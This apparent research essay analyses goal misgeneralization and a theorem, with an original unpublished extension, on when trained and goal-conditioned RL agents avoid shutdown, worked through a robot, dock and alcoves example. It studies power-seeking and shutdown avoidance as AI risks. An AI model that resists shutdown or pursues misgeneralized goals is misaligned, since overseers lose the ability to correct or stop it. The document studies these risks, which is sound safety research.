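# Which goal mappings fit an agent's training, and whether they predict power-seeking

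## Agents that take their goal as an input, and what they may learn to pursue

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase those rewards. In the simplest case, the agent has one task and the rule for assigning rewards never changes. Many agents now also take a description of their task as input, such as a picture of the item to fetch, a code for one of several destinations, or a sentence in English. Developers cannot train these agents on every description a user may enter, or in every environment where they may have to act. So it matters what such an agent will pursue in situations it wasn't trained on, and in particular whether it will try to avoid being shut down.

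Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied the narrower case of an agent with a single learned goal. They proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that most of the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They did not consider agents that receive their goal as an input. Such an agent may have learned a different aim for each input, so there is more uncertainty about what it will pursue.

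### States, rewards and delay

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a simplified model of an agent making choices over time. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. Krakovna and Kramar assume finitely many states and actions and attach reward to states. The reward is then fully specified by a reward vector, which lists one number for each state.

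A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

Suppose a robot is at the entrance of a new wing of a building. The entrance has four exits. One leads straight to a shutdown dock, where the robot's run ends. The others lead to three alcoves, one, two and three steps away, where the robot can stay indefinitely. All passages run one way, and none connects the wing with the rest of the building. The entrance, the dock, the three alcoves and the three corridor squares on the way to the farther alcoves make eight states, so a reward vector for the wing has eight numbers.

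Suppose the dock gives a reward of 5, the nearest alcove gives 1 and the other six states give nothing. The robot can enter the dock only once, so it gets 5 in total there (counting the first step at full value). In the alcove it collects 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the alcove's discounted rewards sum to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so the optimal policy is to go to the alcove. With $\gamma = 0.5$, later steps count for less and the sum is only 2, so the optimal policy is to go to the dock.

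### One policy for many goals

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal along with the state. Researchers write this policy as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that researchers use such a policy because it can replace a separate one for every task. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), the trainer samples a goal at the start of each episode (one run of the agent from start to finish), the agent acts, and a reward function that depends on the goal scores the result. The goal is most often a state to reach, though *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that it can also be given in natural language.

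The reward is usually sparse. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) define a reward of 1 for reaching the goal state and 0 otherwise, which the agent can collect at most once. A goal three steps away is then worth $\gamma^3$, or about 0.73 with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, so the best policy reaches the goal as soon as possible. In training, they used 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere because this worked better in practice. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses the same rule with a tolerance around the goal.

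If every run goes on forever, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. It can change the best policy when the agent can end its own run. An agent that can't reach its goal does best to shut down immediately if it loses a point at every step, but it gains nothing by shutting down if it gets 0 at every step. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, which rules out agents that lose a point at every step.

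### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward may still learn to pursue something other than what the reward measures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one experiment, an agent that had learned to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in an environment unlike the one it trained in, yet still acts capably and appears to optimize some other reward. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimize the behavioral objective.

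Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent does not know it at the start. During training, the agent learned to follow a bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it too, skilfully avoiding obstacles, even though its reward became increasingly negative and it could observe the penalties. The training reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for visiting the spheres in the correct order, but following the bot had required the same movements during training.

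When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count that as simply a failure of capability, and a less harmful one, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, far better than the agent that followed the misleading bot. Goal misgeneralization also differs from goal misspecification, in which the training reward itself fails to capture what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers can run into both at once.

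The problem arises because the training data are ambiguous, so two settings of a neural network's parameters can do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. According to Shah and colleagues, which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. They think that almost every real-world problem meets these conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

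In what follows, an agent's pursued objective is the reward vector that best describes what its behaviour aims at, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to it. Shah and colleagues similarly count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the agent doesn't represent the goal internally or desire anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar also start from internal representations of this sort but, for simplicity, treat a learned goal as a reward function.

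### From goal inputs to goal mappings

When an agent takes its goal as an input, there can be a further mismatch between what that input means under the trainers' reward function and what it means under the agent's policy. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) describes the goal variable as a parameter of the reward function that indicates which reward function the agent aims to maximise. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a pair of a compact code and a function that measures progress towards the goal, and adds that the learned policy also gives the code its meaning. The two meanings can therefore differ, and nothing forces them to agree outside training. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* treats the goal sampled at the start of a run as what the agent intended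 to achieve. This shorthand is harmless as long as training has worked as planned, but it is wrong for an agent that misgeneralizes.

The goal input is the code, image or instruction that the agent receives. The pursued objective is what the agent then aims at. A goal mapping is the function that assigns one pursued objective to each possible goal input.

Before the robot came to the new wing, engineers trained it in other rooms of the building with two goal inputs. They rewarded it for driving to a red pad after "red" and to a blue pad after "blue", and they never gave it "green". Many goal mappings fit that training. One sends each colour word to pads of that colour, including green. Another handles "red" and "blue" correctly but treats every unfamiliar word as "blue". If the red pad was on the left in every training room, another mapping that fits sends "red" to whatever is on the left.

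None of these mappings yet determines what the robot does at the entrance of the wing, where there are no pads. That depends on the value its objective gives each of the wing's eight states under each of the three possible inputs, which makes 24 numbers. The training record is compatible with any non-negative values for all 24, because the robot never visited the wing and cannot reach it from the training rooms. The record does constrain the robot's objectives for "red" and "blue" in the rooms where it trained, but it does not constrain the objective for "green" anywhere.

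A goal mapping can be written as one large goal. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes the standard method, which makes the goal part of the state and keeps it constant throughout the run. The robot's wing then has 24 states, eight for each input, and a single reward vector covers them all. This is formally correct, but the vector doesn't show which entries belong to the same input, which makes it easy to overlook the question of whether an agent's objective after "green" has anything to do with its objective after "red".

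In a real network it probably does, since the same parameters produce the response to every input. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then followed instructions in French as well. This is encouraging, although the model's earlier training on general text probably included plenty of French. It can also be unclear which inputs are new to an agent. Some methods relabel an old run with the goal the agent happened to reach, so the agent trains on goal inputs that nobody gave it during the run. Those inputs should be counted as trained.

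### Power-seeking and shutdown

AI-safety researchers discuss shutdown avoidance as one form of power-seeking, which has a technical sense here. In 2021 work that Ngo and colleagues summarise, Alexander Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by its average value across a wide range of reward functions. A state that keeps many outcomes available scores high, because the agent can probably still get whatever the reward function favours. A policy seeks power if it tends to move towards such states.

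If we draw the rewards for the dock and the nearest alcove in the wing at random between 0 and 1, each averages one half. The robot receives the dock's reward once but the alcove's at every step, for a discounted total that averages 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The exits that avoid the dock also lead to three places where the robot could settle, and its objective might favour any one of them.

Krakovna and Kramar study exactly this kind of choice, in which one action leads to shutdown and all others keep the agent running. They count any of the other actions as avoiding shutdown, so a robot that drives into an alcove and stays there permanently avoids shutdown just as much as one that hides from its operators. Avoiding shutdown in this sense includes much milder behaviour than "power-seeking" suggests, and whether that behaviour is dangerous depends on what else the agent could do in the same situation.

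### Probable and predictive

All of this assumes that it is useful to describe agents as having objectives. In 2023 Rohin Shah, the lead author of the goal misgeneralization paper with the coloured spheres, set two requirements for a notion of "objective", both of which appear in Krakovna and Kramar's title. The notion should be probable, meaning there is good reason to expect trained systems to have an objective in that sense, and predictive, meaning that knowing the objective tells us something about behaviour in new situations.

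Shah doubted that any available definition of "objective" met both demands. If the word means the reward function used in training, every agent trained by reward has an objective, but it may reveal little about later behaviour, as the agent that followed the wrong bot shows. If it means any reward function that explains the agent's behaviour in training, the agent has far too many objectives, and they imply different behaviour in new situations. A single simple aim that the agent pursues everywhere would make prediction easy, but Shah saw no strong argument that deep learning must produce agents of that kind. He preferred to avoid the word and state directly what the agent did in training, what one expects it to do in a given new situation, and why.

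Krakovna and Kramar use the notion that yields too many candidates. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward vectors under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal, and do not try to find out which one the agent has learned. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any member of the set, and most members favour the same choice in the new situation, one can predict that choice without knowing the agent's objective.

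Shah's demands are harder to meet for a goal mapping than for a single goal. After "red", the robot has a history of competent behaviour from which to infer an objective. After "green", it might simply drive in circles, much as the agent with the flipped view got stuck, and then it would be pursuing no objective from which to predict its behaviour. Anyone who predicts that the robot will probably avoid the dock after "green" has to give reasons to think that it will pursue something and that most of what it might pursue lies in the alcoves.

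## The shutdown theorem for an agent with one learned goal

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a counting result. For every goal that makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, they construct several others that also fit the agent's training but make shutdown a bad choice. The method and the definition of power given above both come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). That paper proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. An example with three outcomes shows how the counting works.

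### Three outcomes in Pac-Man

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) imagine an agent playing the video game Pac-Man that can either let a nearby ghost kill it or escape and finish at a cherry or an apple. The agent gives each of the three outcomes a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome, and picks the outcome with the highest utility. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them.

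| Ghost | One fruit | Other fruit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives |

The agent survives in four cases out of six because there are two fruits and one ghost. Turner and Tadepalli reach the same ratio in a way that also works in larger environments. They start from an assignment of utilities under which the agent dies. If they swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's, the agent goes for the cherry, and if they swap it with the apple's, the agent goes for the apple. Every assignment that leads to death therefore yields two that lead to survival, and no survival assignment turns up twice, so at least twice as many assignments lead to survival as to death.

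Any three different numbers would give the same result, so the count doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. But it gives a probability only if the six assignments are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Orbits and n-to-1 majorities

Let $\Theta$ be the set of parameters that a decision procedure might have, such as all the reward vectors an agent might be optimizing. A permutation $\phi$ rearranges the entries of a vector. The orbit of a vector $\theta$ inside $\Theta$ is the set of all rearrangements of $\theta$ that belong to $\Theta$. In the Pac-Man example, the orbit is the six rows of the table.

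Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of options, and let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure chooses something from $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The procedure chooses $B$ over $A$ for an $n$-to-1 majority if, in every orbit,

$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\right| \;\geq\; n \left|\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}\right|.$$

Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure multiply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for each orbit, there are $n$ permutations with the following properties whenever one applies them to vectors that favour $A$:

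- each permutation turns the vector into one that favours $B$;
- the new vector still belongs to $\Theta$;
- two different permutations never produce the same vector, even from different starting points.

They prove that such a procedure chooses $B$ for an $n$-to-1 majority. Suppose $m$ vectors in an orbit favour $A$. Each of the $n$ permutations is reversible, so it turns these into $m$ different vectors that favour $B$. The results of different permutations don't overlap, so at least $nm$ vectors in the orbit favour $B$. Therefore, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the vectors that favour either side favour $B$.

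The proof does not require the agent to choose optimally. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random still ends at a fruit two times out of three. The proof does require that a change of parameters can redirect the choice, so the theorem does not cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its utilities are.

An agent may also be impossible to redirect because it isn't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must cross deadly rooms to collect treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so rearranging those rewards cannot make it leave. They expect algorithms that explore better to be more retargetable, and so to show stronger tendencies of this kind. Predicting that an agent will avoid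 shutdown therefore requires assuming that it can find and reach the alternatives.

### Counting only the goals that fit training

Training rules out many reward vectors, so a count over all possible ones is weak evidence about a trained agent. Krakovna and Kramar instead count only within the training-compatible goal set, which they call $G_T$.

The definition of $G_T$ divides the states into $S_{\text{train}}$, which the agent visited during training, and $S_{\text{ood}}$ (for "out of distribution"), which it did not. A reward vector belongs to $G_T$ if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward according to that vector.

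If the robot from the earlier example has learned only one task, driving to the red pad, the eight entries for the new wing can still be any non-negative numbers.

The theorem concerns what Krakovna and Kramar call the shutdown setting, in which the agent is in an unvisited state $s_{\text{new}}$. The set $A_0$ contains only the shutdown action, which leads with certainty to an unvisited terminal state $s_{\text{term}}$. The set $A_1$ contains all other actions. For the robot, $s_{\text{new}}$ is the entrance, $s_{\text{term}}$ is the dock, and $A_1$ contains the three exits that lead towards the alcoves.

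Applying Turner and Tadepalli's result requires permutations that turn a goal favouring shutdown into one favouring some other action. As in Pac-Man, these are swaps, each exchanging the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which is a state that some policy is certain to keep returning to. The three alcoves are recurrent because the robot can stay in them, but the corridor squares are not, because the passages run one way.

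### What a swap does

The advantage of a recurrent state is that the agent can collect its reward many times. Krakovna and Kramar measure this with the expected discounted visit count,

$$V = p_1 + \gamma\, p_2 + \gamma^2 p_3 + \dots,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the agent is in the recurrent state at step $t$ if it follows a policy that goes there and keeps returning. The count grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A terminal state has a count of exactly 1 here, because the agent collects its reward once and the run ends.

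Now suppose that shutdown is optimal for a reward vector, and that some recurrent state has a visit count $V$ greater than 1. Let $r_{\text{term}}$ and $r_{\text{rec}}$ be the rewards of the two states. Going to the recurrent state and staying near it is worth at least $V r_{\text{rec}}$, because no state along the way has a negative reward. Since shutdown is at least as good,

$$r_{\text{term}} \geq V r_{\text{rec}} > r_{\text{rec}}.$$

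After the swap, the recurrent state gives $r_{\text{term}}$ at every visit and shutdown gives only $r_{\text{rec}}$. Going to the recurrent state is now worth at least $V r_{\text{term}}$, which is more than $r_{\text{term}}$ and so more than $r_{\text{rec}}$. Shutdown is no longer optimal. (The strict inequalities fail if every state within reach gives zero, but then all choices are equally good.)

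For the robot, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the visit count of the nearest alcove is 10, as worked out earlier. The middle alcove takes one more step to reach, so its count is 9, and the far alcove takes two more, so its count is 8.1. Suppose the robot's goal gives 5 for the dock, 0.2 for the nearest alcove, 0.1 for the middle one, 0.3 for the far one, and nothing elsewhere. The dock is worth 5 and the alcoves are worth 2, 0.9 and 2.43, so the robot shuts down. Swapping the dock's reward with the nearest alcove's makes that alcove worth 50. The same swap with the middle alcove makes it worth 45, and with the far alcove, 40.5. Under each of the three swapped goals, the robot goes to an alcove instead of the dock.

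These swaps meet Turner and Tadepalli's conditions. Each one changes the agent's choice. Krakovna and Kramar argue that each leaves the goal compatible with training, because it affects only states that the agent never visited. No two swaps can produce the same vector, because each swap leaves the alcove it involves with a higher reward than the other two. So if $n$ recurrent states within reach have a visit count above 1, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For the robot, $n = 3$ and the bound is three quarters.

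A swap can fail when the visit count is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the far alcove's count is 0.9. If the dock gives a reward of 1 and the far alcove 0.95, the dock is better. Swapping the rewards makes the alcove worth 0.9 and the dock 0.95, so the dock is still better. This is why the theorem requires a high discount factor, and why the number of usable alcoves falls as the discount factor falls.

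### From a count to a probability

To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. Whether real training works this way is discussed later. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't specify what "equally likely" means when there are infinitely many reward functions, and suggests considering only a finite set by capping and rounding the rewards.

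Some restriction is unavoidable. Doubling every entry of a reward vector compatible with training gives another compatible vector, so the set of such vectors is unbounded, and no uniform distribution over it exists. The bound holds as long as exchanging the rewards of the dock and an alcove never makes a goal more or less likely, which is a weaker condition than uniformity. Drawing the wing's rewards independently from the same distribution satisfies it.

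With such a draw we can also compute the exact probability and compare it with the bound. Suppose the rewards of the dock and the three alcoves are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the other states in the wing give nothing. Let the dock's reward be $x$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shutdown is optimal only if the alcoves give at most $x/10$, $x/9$ and $x/8.1$ respectively. The probability of that is $x^3/729$, and averaging over $x$ gives

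$$\int_0^1 \frac{x^3}{729}\,dx = \frac{1}{2916}.$$

So the robot avoids shutdown with probability about 0.9997, far above the guaranteed minimum of 0.75. For less patient robots, both figures are lower and the gap between them is wider.

| Discount factor | Visit counts of the alcoves | $n$ | Guaranteed share avoiding shutdown | Probability with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.9997 |
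| 0.6 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.9 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.84 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the middle alcove has a visit count of exactly 1, which does not satisfy the strict condition, so only the nearest alcove qualifies.

The bound is loose because it depends only on how many alcoves have a visit count above 1, so a count of 1.01 adds as much to $n$ as a count of 10. The bound would be exact if only one of the four places, the dock or an alcove, gave any reward and each was equally likely to be that place. The robot would then shut down exactly one time in four, however patient it was. The theorem covers every distribution that treats the four places alike, including this one, so its bound can't be tighter.

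The value of $n$ also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. If we described each alcove as four squares, with the robot free to stay on any of them, $n$ would rise from 3 to 12 and the guaranteed share from 3/4 to 12/13, even though the building was the same. So $n/(n+1)$ does not measure how strongly a particular robot tends to avoid shutdown.

### How often shutdown pays

The probability of 1/2916 depends heavily on how many times the agent is assumed to collect the shutdown state's reward. Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect it once. Turner and colleagues instead model a terminal state as one that leads back to itself whatever the agent does, so the agent stays there forever and collects the reward at every step. A terminal state the agent is already in therefore has a total weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

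Under this convention, the dock with reward $x$ is worth $10x$ to the robot when $\gamma = 0.9$. Shutdown is optimal if the nearest alcove gives at most $x$, the middle one at most $x/0.9$ and the far one at most $x/0.81$. Since no reward exceeds 1, the last two limits stop mattering once $x$ is large enough, and the probability of shutdown is

$$\int_0^{0.81}\frac{x^3}{0.729}\,dx + \int_{0.81}^{0.9}\frac{x^2}{0.9}\,dx + \int_{0.9}^{1}x\,dx \;\approx\; 0.148 + 0.073 + 0.095 \;\approx\; 0.32.$$

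That is nearly a thousand times as high as 1/2916. The robot still avoids shutdown about 68% of the time, less than the 75% that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem guarantees under their convention. Their proof fails here because the dock can now give as much reward per step as an alcove, and it is closer than two of them. Suppose the dock and the middle alcove both give 0.5 and the others give nothing. The robot goes to the dock, and it still does after those two rewards are swapped, because they are equal. Only the swap with the nearest alcove always works, so the argument guarantees only that the robot avoids shutdown at least half the time.

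As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distance stops mattering. Under Krakovna and Kramar's convention, the probability of shutdown then falls to zero, because an alcove gives reward forever and the dock only once. Under Turner and colleagues' convention, it falls only to 1/4, since each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward. This agrees with one of their results, that for most reward functions, agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited time tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever, including a shutdown state.

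Turner and colleagues' definition of power fits the same picture. In full, the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest value obtainable from $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely being in $s$, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With uniform rewards the dock has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The entrance has a power approaching 4/5 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because that is the average of the highest of four draws.

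Neither convention is correct for all goals. If a learned goal concerns only what happens while the agent is running, giving the reward for shutdown only once seems reasonable and matches how training usually works, since an agent receives no reward after its run ends. But a goal may concern the state of the world. If the robot's goal is for a crate to be in a certain place, the crate stays there after the robot shuts down and the goal continues to be met, which a one-time reward cannot represent.

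*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead represents shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The set can contain many states, which again affects the count. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, their theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that one should either accept this as an easy fix for shutdown avoidance or doubt that counting states is a good guide to what agents will do.

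### The assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions. Each one does a particular job in the argument:

- The agent learns a goal during training. The proof also takes its behaviour in the new situation to be optimal for that goal, even though the agent has never practised there.
- Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set. Without this, the theorem is only a statement about the number of goals.
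- There are finitely many states and actions. This makes every orbit finite, so that one can count its members.
- No reward is negative. Suppose the corridor square before the middle alcove gave −20. Moving a reward of 1 from the dock to that alcove would make the trip worth $9 - 20 = -11$, and the robot would not go.
- The discount factor is high. At least one recurrent state must have a visit count above 1.
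- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. This ensures that all the recurrent states it can reach are among those whose rewards training has left open.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a review of formal work on power-seeking, notes that the theorem is a mathematical result, not an experimental one. The theorem replaces one idealized assumption, that the agent optimizes its training reward, with another, that the agent acquires some goal compatible with its training.

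That is an improvement, since agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal competently, as in the video game whose coin the researchers moved. But the theorem still assumes optimal behaviour in an unfamiliar place. Turner and Tadepalli's more general result suggests that one could relax this assumption, because it covers any decision procedure that swaps can redirect. One would then have to show that a particular trained agent can be redirected in the wing, not merely that some optimal policy can.

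### An unused door

The argument that swapped goals stay compatible with training has a gap. Krakovna and Kramar correctly reason that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states leaves the rewards received in training unchanged. But whether the agent's behaviour was optimal also depends on the rewards it could have received by acting differently. If it could have reached the unvisited states but never did, their rewards matter too. This objection is not in their paper and is not a published result. It assumes that "highest expected reward" in their definition means the highest expected discounted total.

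Suppose the engineers had trained the robot in a room with a one-way door to the entrance of the new wing. The robot learned to drive around a loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and it never went through the door. A goal that also gives 10 for the dock and 0 for everything else in the wing, including the entrance, is compatible with this training. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the loop is worth 10, while going through the door is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the robot receives nothing at the entrance before it reaches the dock. If a robot with this goal were placed at the entrance, it would go to the dock and shut down.

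Swapping the rewards of the dock and the nearest alcove makes going through the door and settling in the alcove worth $0.9 \times 10 \times 10 = 90$. A robot with this new goal would have left the training room, which is not what the robot did, so the goal is outside the training-compatible set. The proof requires the swapped goal to stay inside that set.

In this case, training provides evidence about the wing. The robot could have gone there but stayed on the loop, so whatever its goal is, the wing cannot be worth much more than the loop. This limits the alcoves' rewards more than the dock's, because the robot can collect an alcove's reward repeatedly. For staying on the loop to remain optimal, the dock's reward can be as high as 11.1, but the nearest alcove's can be at most 1.11.

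The conclusion may still hold in a weaker form. Suppose we hold the loop's reward at 1, set the rewards for the entrance and corridors to 0, and draw the other four rewards uniformly from all the values that fit the training. The total values of the dock and the three alcoves are then independent and uniform between 0 and 11.1. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the robot shuts down with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2916 if there is no door.

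The conclusion fails altogether for some other distributions. If the dock and the alcoves can each give only 0 or 10, then any goal that gives 10 for an alcove would have led the robot to leave the training room, so the only compatible goals give 0 for all three alcoves and either 0 or 10 for the dock. The robot shuts down if the dock gives 10 and is indifferent if it gives 0, so no compatible goal makes it better to avoid shutdown.

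The gap closes if we also assume that the agent had no route, even an unused one, from its training states to the shutdown state or to the recurrent states in the swaps. Krakovna and Kramar assume only that there is no route in the opposite direction, which matters less. All three swaps would still work if the robot could drive from the wing back to the training rooms but not the other way. The original version of the robot's wing meets the added assumption. So does the coin game, because the agent cannot get from a level with the coin at the end to one with the coin elsewhere.

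Another way to save the theorem is to compare the agent's behaviour only with alternatives it tried during training. A robot that never went through the door may have learned nothing about what lies behind it, and we could then infer nothing about its goal from its failure to go there. On this reading the swapped goals remain compatible and the theorem holds. But anyone applying it to a real agent would need to know what the agent explored in training, as well as which states it visits once trained.

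## Extending the theorem to an unknown mapping from goal inputs to objectives

When an agent takes its goal as an input, we should count whole goal mappings instead of single reward vectors. The following derivation from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is original and has not been published or peer reviewed.

### Which mappings fit the training

For each goal input $g$, let $S_{\text{train}}(g)$ be the states the agent visited in training when its input was $g$. Let $C(g)$ be Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set, based on those states alone. A goal mapping $m$ is training-compatible if $m(g)$ belongs to $C(g)$ for every input $g$.

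For the robot, $C(\text{red})$ contains every non-negative vector that makes driving to the red pad the best choice in the training rooms, and $C(\text{blue})$ is defined the same way for the blue pad. $C(\text{green})$ contains every non-negative vector, because the robot never acted on "green".

To build a compatible mapping, we pick one vector from each set. Nothing in the definition makes the pick for one input depend on the pick for another, so the set of compatible mappings is a product:

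$$M_T = C(\text{red}) \times C(\text{blue}) \times C(\text{green}) \times \dots$$

Suppose we cap and round the rewards to keep the sets finite, and that $C(\text{red})$ then has 1,000 members. Each member appears in the same number of mappings, because it can be combined with any choice of objectives for the other words. So if every mapping is equally likely, each member has probability 1/1,000, and learning which one the robot has doesn't change the probabilities of its objectives after "blue". Choosing a mapping uniformly at random is therefore the same as choosing an objective uniformly and independently for each input.

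### A trained input in a new place

Suppose the robot stands at the entrance of the wing and has just received "red". Krakovna and Kramar's theorem covers this case if we use the 24-state version of the wing, in which the goal input is part of the state. The input never changes during a run, so the robot can reach the three alcove states with "red" but none with "blue" or "green". That leaves three swaps instead of nine, so the robot avoids the dock under at least 3/4 of the compatible mappings, the same bound as for a robot with one goal.

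A state can now be new for one input even if the agent visited it in training for another. If the engineers had trained the robot in the wing after "blue" but never after "red", the theorem would still apply there after "red". The condition about unused doors also applies separately to each input. For "red", it matters only whether the robot could have reached the wing from the states it visited after "red".

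Since the draws are independent, the probabilities for different words multiply. The probability that the robot avoids the dock after every one of ten words is at least $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 0.06. This minimum is exact if, for each word, only one of the four places gives any reward and each place is equally likely to be that one. In that case, an operator who tried all ten words would have a 94% chance of finding one that sends the robot to the dock. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, the operator's chance is about 10/2916, or 0.3%. So the theorem gives a useful minimum for each word but little information about whether some word would work.

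Separate draws also have an implausible consequence. Suppose the engineers had also trained the robot with a third word, "dock", and it had driven to the shutdown dock in every training room after hearing it. In the wing, its objective after "dock" is as open as its objective after "red", so at least 3/4 of the compatible mappings make it avoid the dock when told to go there. Most people would expect a robot that had obeyed "dock" in fifty rooms to obey it in the next one. That expectation depends on a link between the old docks and the new one, which the product of sets leaves out.

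### An untrained input

When the goal input is "green", the theorem applies even in rooms the robot knows well. The robot has visited no states with that input, so the assumptions about visited states hold automatically, and we can swap the rewards of any two places.

Suppose a training room has a dock, where the robot shuts down, and ten pads of different colours, one of them green. All are one step from the robot, and it can stay on any pad. The engineers gave only the commands "red" and "blue" in this room. If the robot is now told "green", there are ten swaps, so at least 10/11 of the compatible mappings make it avoid the dock. With independent rewards uniform on $[0, 1]$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, shutdown is optimal only if every pad gives at most a tenth of the dock's reward, which has a probability of about one in 110 billion.

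But the robot has no particular reason to choose the green pad. Each of the ten pads is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot drives to the green one about one time in ten. If the green pad is three steps away and the others are still one step away, its reward has to exceed all the others by enough to make up for the delay, and the probability falls to

$$\int_0^1 (0.81x)^9\,dx = \frac{0.81^9}{10} \approx 0.015.$$

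The robot is even less likely to have the intended objective. If each pad gives a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible combinations of rewards, and only one rewards the green pad alone. A robot that drives to the green pad on one occasion has probably learned something else that happens to favour the green pad on that occasion.

These figures still assume that the robot competently pursues some objective after "green".

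### When inputs share structure

Separate draws would suit an agent that learned from scratch how to respond to each input, but real agents usually have one network for all inputs. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) studied what such an agent can gain from sharing parameters across goals. A value function gives the expected future reward from each state. They argue that a system with a separate value function for each goal, and no shared parameters, cannot use what the goals have in common.

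The researchers put the correct values for many goals in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then compressed the table by giving each state and each goal a short list of numbers. Multiplying a state's list by a goal's list item by item and adding up the products recovers the entry for that pair. In a small grid world with four rooms, three numbers per list were enough to reproduce the broad pattern. One number seemed to separate corners from the interior of a room, and the other two together seemed to encode which room the agent was in. When the researchers hid some entries, the compressed table still led to good policies, which got worse only gradually as more entries were hidden.

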